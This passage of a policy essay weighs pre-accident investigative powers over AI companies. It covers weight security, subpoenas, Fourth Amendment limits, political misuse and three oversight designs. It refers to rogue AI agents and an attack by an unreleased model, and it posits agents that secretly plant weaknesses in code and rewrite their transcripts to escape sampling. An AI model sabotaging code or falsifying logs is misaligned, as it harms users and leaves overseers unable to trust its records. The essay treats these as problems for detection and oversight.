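Embedding staff may be worth some loss of independence, because they hear about problems before anyone writes a report. The sensible precaution is to have outsiders check a sample of their conclusions.

### Secrets and stolen models

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced governments. It says companies should guard against both insider and outside threats. Giving investigators access to company systems before an accident adds to the number of people a spy could bribe or trick.

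However, an investigator seldom needs a copy of the weights, because she can run the model and read transcripts on the company's own computers. But after she leaves, she depends on the company for any further checks, as METR and Redwood found when they could no longer check how one of the episodes they described had ended. A sealed copy of the evidence, which the company stores but cannot change, would reduce this problem.

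Commercial secrets mainly affect what an investigator can publish. In its October assessment, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since speeding up rivals could be dangerous. METR was still allowed to say publicly that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

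A public investigator could work in a similar way, but an official who does not work for the company should decide what stays secret. It is already a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The public would have to trust the investigator's summary, but investigators would still see everything. The objection therefore supports security rules and limits on publication more than denying access.

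### Would companies stop volunteering?

Subpoena power before an accident could discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. A company that expects a subpoena may tell its lawyers to answer only the exact question asked, whereas OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand transcripts that no law required it to share. This objection is serious because voluntary access has produced the best public evidence so far about rogue AI agents.

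Aviation, though, combines compulsory investigation with confidential reporting. The NTSB can compel people to give evidence, and pilots and other staff can report mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could punish them. The FAA generally does not penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. The system has received more than two million reports.

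That suggests compulsion does less damage when a separate organisation receives the voluntary reports and cannot use them to punish anyone. The evidence is weaker for companies, because reporting a mistake protects a pilot personally but may not protect an AI company from lawsuits by the people it harmed.

Voluntary access also covers only the companies that agree to it. Amodei, whose company has been unusually open to evaluators, makes much the same point in an essay that VandeHei and Allen quote: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A legal power matters most for companies with something to hide, because they are the least likely to grant access voluntarily.

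### Inspections without cause

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. The main recent case on business records is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. It held that a hotel must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it can be penalized for refusing.

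The Court recognises an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987) it set three conditions for inspections without a warrant:

- the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business;
- the inspections must be necessary to the regulation;
- the law must limit when, where and what officials inspect, so that it can take the place of a warrant.

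The majority in *Patel* said the Court had put only four industries in this category: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

Whether the exception for closely regulated industries covers AI developers is a harder question than whether it covers hotels. The developers' own leaders call the technology dangerous, which helps the government's argument. But the Court has given weight to a long history of close regulation, and most rules on advanced AI are only a year or two old, so legislators would be unwise to rely on the exception.

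An AI investigator could act before an accident without cause in the ordinary sense, provided that companies could object to a judge first. This would give supporters of such powers most of what they want. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may demand records just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law, if the request is relevant and reasonably specific. For on-site inspections, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) allows a judge to issue a warrant under a neutral plan, such as random selection, without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

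That takes time, and a model can change a great deal before a judge rules. In *Patel*, the Court noted that police who suspect a hotelier of planning to tamper with the register can guard it until the hearing. An AI law could partly address the delay in a similar way, by ordering a company to preserve its transcripts while a judge considers the objection. Embedding government staff in a company indefinitely goes well beyond any of these cases. It would probably require a licensing system like the one for nuclear plants, whose operators accept inspectors as a condition of their licences.

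### Political misuse

A government that can examine a company's files can also use that power to punish the company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, under a White House order on the review of advanced models, the director of the National Security Agency would help decide which models to examine. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, supported much of the order but warned that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration at the time.

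This danger has grown now that, as Gadinis argues, almost every federal agency answers to the president. A president could order an inquiry into a critic or stop one into a friend. Setting clear triggers for inquiries and choosing some companies for inspection at random would make that harder. Congress could also place the investigator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss alone. An investigator there could publish its findings, but the Constitution would probably prevent it from imposing penalties.

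An investigator is less tempting to misuse against a company than a licensing agency, because a damaging report takes time and the company can dispute it, whereas refusing a licence stops a product at once. None of these safeguards is complete, and the risk of misuse may be the hardest objection to answer in the United States at present.

### Big companies and small ones

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, and that the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

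The arithmetic supports his argument up to a point. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. A size threshold like the FRONTIER Act's largely removes the problem, because most custom AI models for businesses would fall far below it.

A threshold could exempt smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which have long worried safety advocates. Regulators could reduce the burden on small developers by requiring them only to keep records and report serious incidents. Anthropic would benefit from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow, which is a good reason to check where it wants the thresholds, but not a reason to dismiss the risks.

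Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. The EU's strict product liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, companies have a reason to prevent harm but can choose how to do it, and small firms avoid yearly audits. But liability requires a victim who survives, notices the harm and can trace it to a defendant, so it is weakest against the failures that investigative powers before an accident are meant to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's answer that regulation should add to liability, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. Regulation and liability work well together because a court could use an investigator's file to learn what the company knew.

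### Three designs and four failures

Legislators could combine these powers in different ways. One design is an advisory panel like NASA's, with a small staff and a legal right to any record it asks for. A second is a permanent investigator that can open an inquiry when it decides, without needing the company's agreement, that a near miss has occurred. A third pairs a reviewer, which examines a system before launch or release and can briefly delay that step, with a separate investigator that has the same powers as in the second design.

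| Failure | Advisory panel with records | Investigator for near misses | Separate reviewer and investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Might find the seal damage, but NASA could ignore it | Could study the damage at least a year earlier | The same, with a chance to hold the launch |
| Starliner | Little gain, since NASA's panel already heard the debate | Could start without NASA declaring a mishap | The same, with questions before the crew flew |
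| Hugging Face | Unlikely to find the message board in time | Could start weeks earlier if it learned of the warnings | No better, unless review covers internal models |
| A failure nobody notices | Some chance, by sampling records | No chance while it waits for a trigger | Some chance, if the reviewer samples records |

In January 1985, a year before the Challenger accident, a shuttle launched after some unusually cold nights, and hot gas damaged seals in both boosters. An investigator starting from this clear near miss would have been better placed than a panel reading files that described the seal damage as acceptable.

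The Rogers Commission later compared seal damage with temperature across all the flights. All four of the coldest launches had suffered damage, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. Three of those four cold launches had taken place by the end of January 1985, so an investigator could have found much of this pattern before the accident. Temperature is the obvious thing to check in hindsight, but she might have spent months on something else. If she had found the pattern, a reviewer with the power to delay a launch could have used it to do so on the cold morning of 28 January 1986, while an investigator without that power would have had to rely on NASA reading her report.

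NASA's safety panel observed the 2024 arguments over the Starliner capsule, so a right to more documents would have added little. An independent investigator could have begun work in June 2024, while NASA was still avoiding the word "mishap". An investigator might have done more good two years earlier, when three thrusters failed on an uncrewed flight and nobody fully explained why. The investigator could then have asked for an explanation before two astronauts boarded. Neither the panel nor an investigator could have made it easier to decide in summer 2024 how to bring the astronauts home, because the data were incomplete.

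Unless the law also covered training and internal use, a review before release would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The near-miss investigator can act only if she hears about the near miss. If she had automatically received OpenAI's first security alert in late June, two weeks before the attack, she would have had time to find the message board but perhaps not to understand it. Preventing the attack would also have required OpenAI to delay its tests, and she could not have forced it to.

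Suppose a company's AI agents sometimes insert a hidden weakness into the software they write, without triggering an alarm. Nobody reports a near miss, so an investigator who has to wait for one never starts. A panel or a reviewer could look for the problem by reading records at random. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company stores a million transcripts a month and the behaviour appears in 200 of them.

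- A random sample of 1,000 transcripts has about an 18% chance of including at least one of the 200.
- A sample of 10,000 has about an 86% chance.
- If the reader recognises the behaviour only half the time, the chance with 10,000 falls to about 63%.

A small panel could not read ten thousand long transcripts itself, so it would need AI readers and some way to check their work. The easiest way to improve the near-miss investigator's role would be to let her draw such a sample every month without waiting for a trigger. Sampling would still fail if the agents had rewritten their transcripts, unless she also compared them with a record the agents could not access, such as a separate log of what their computers did.
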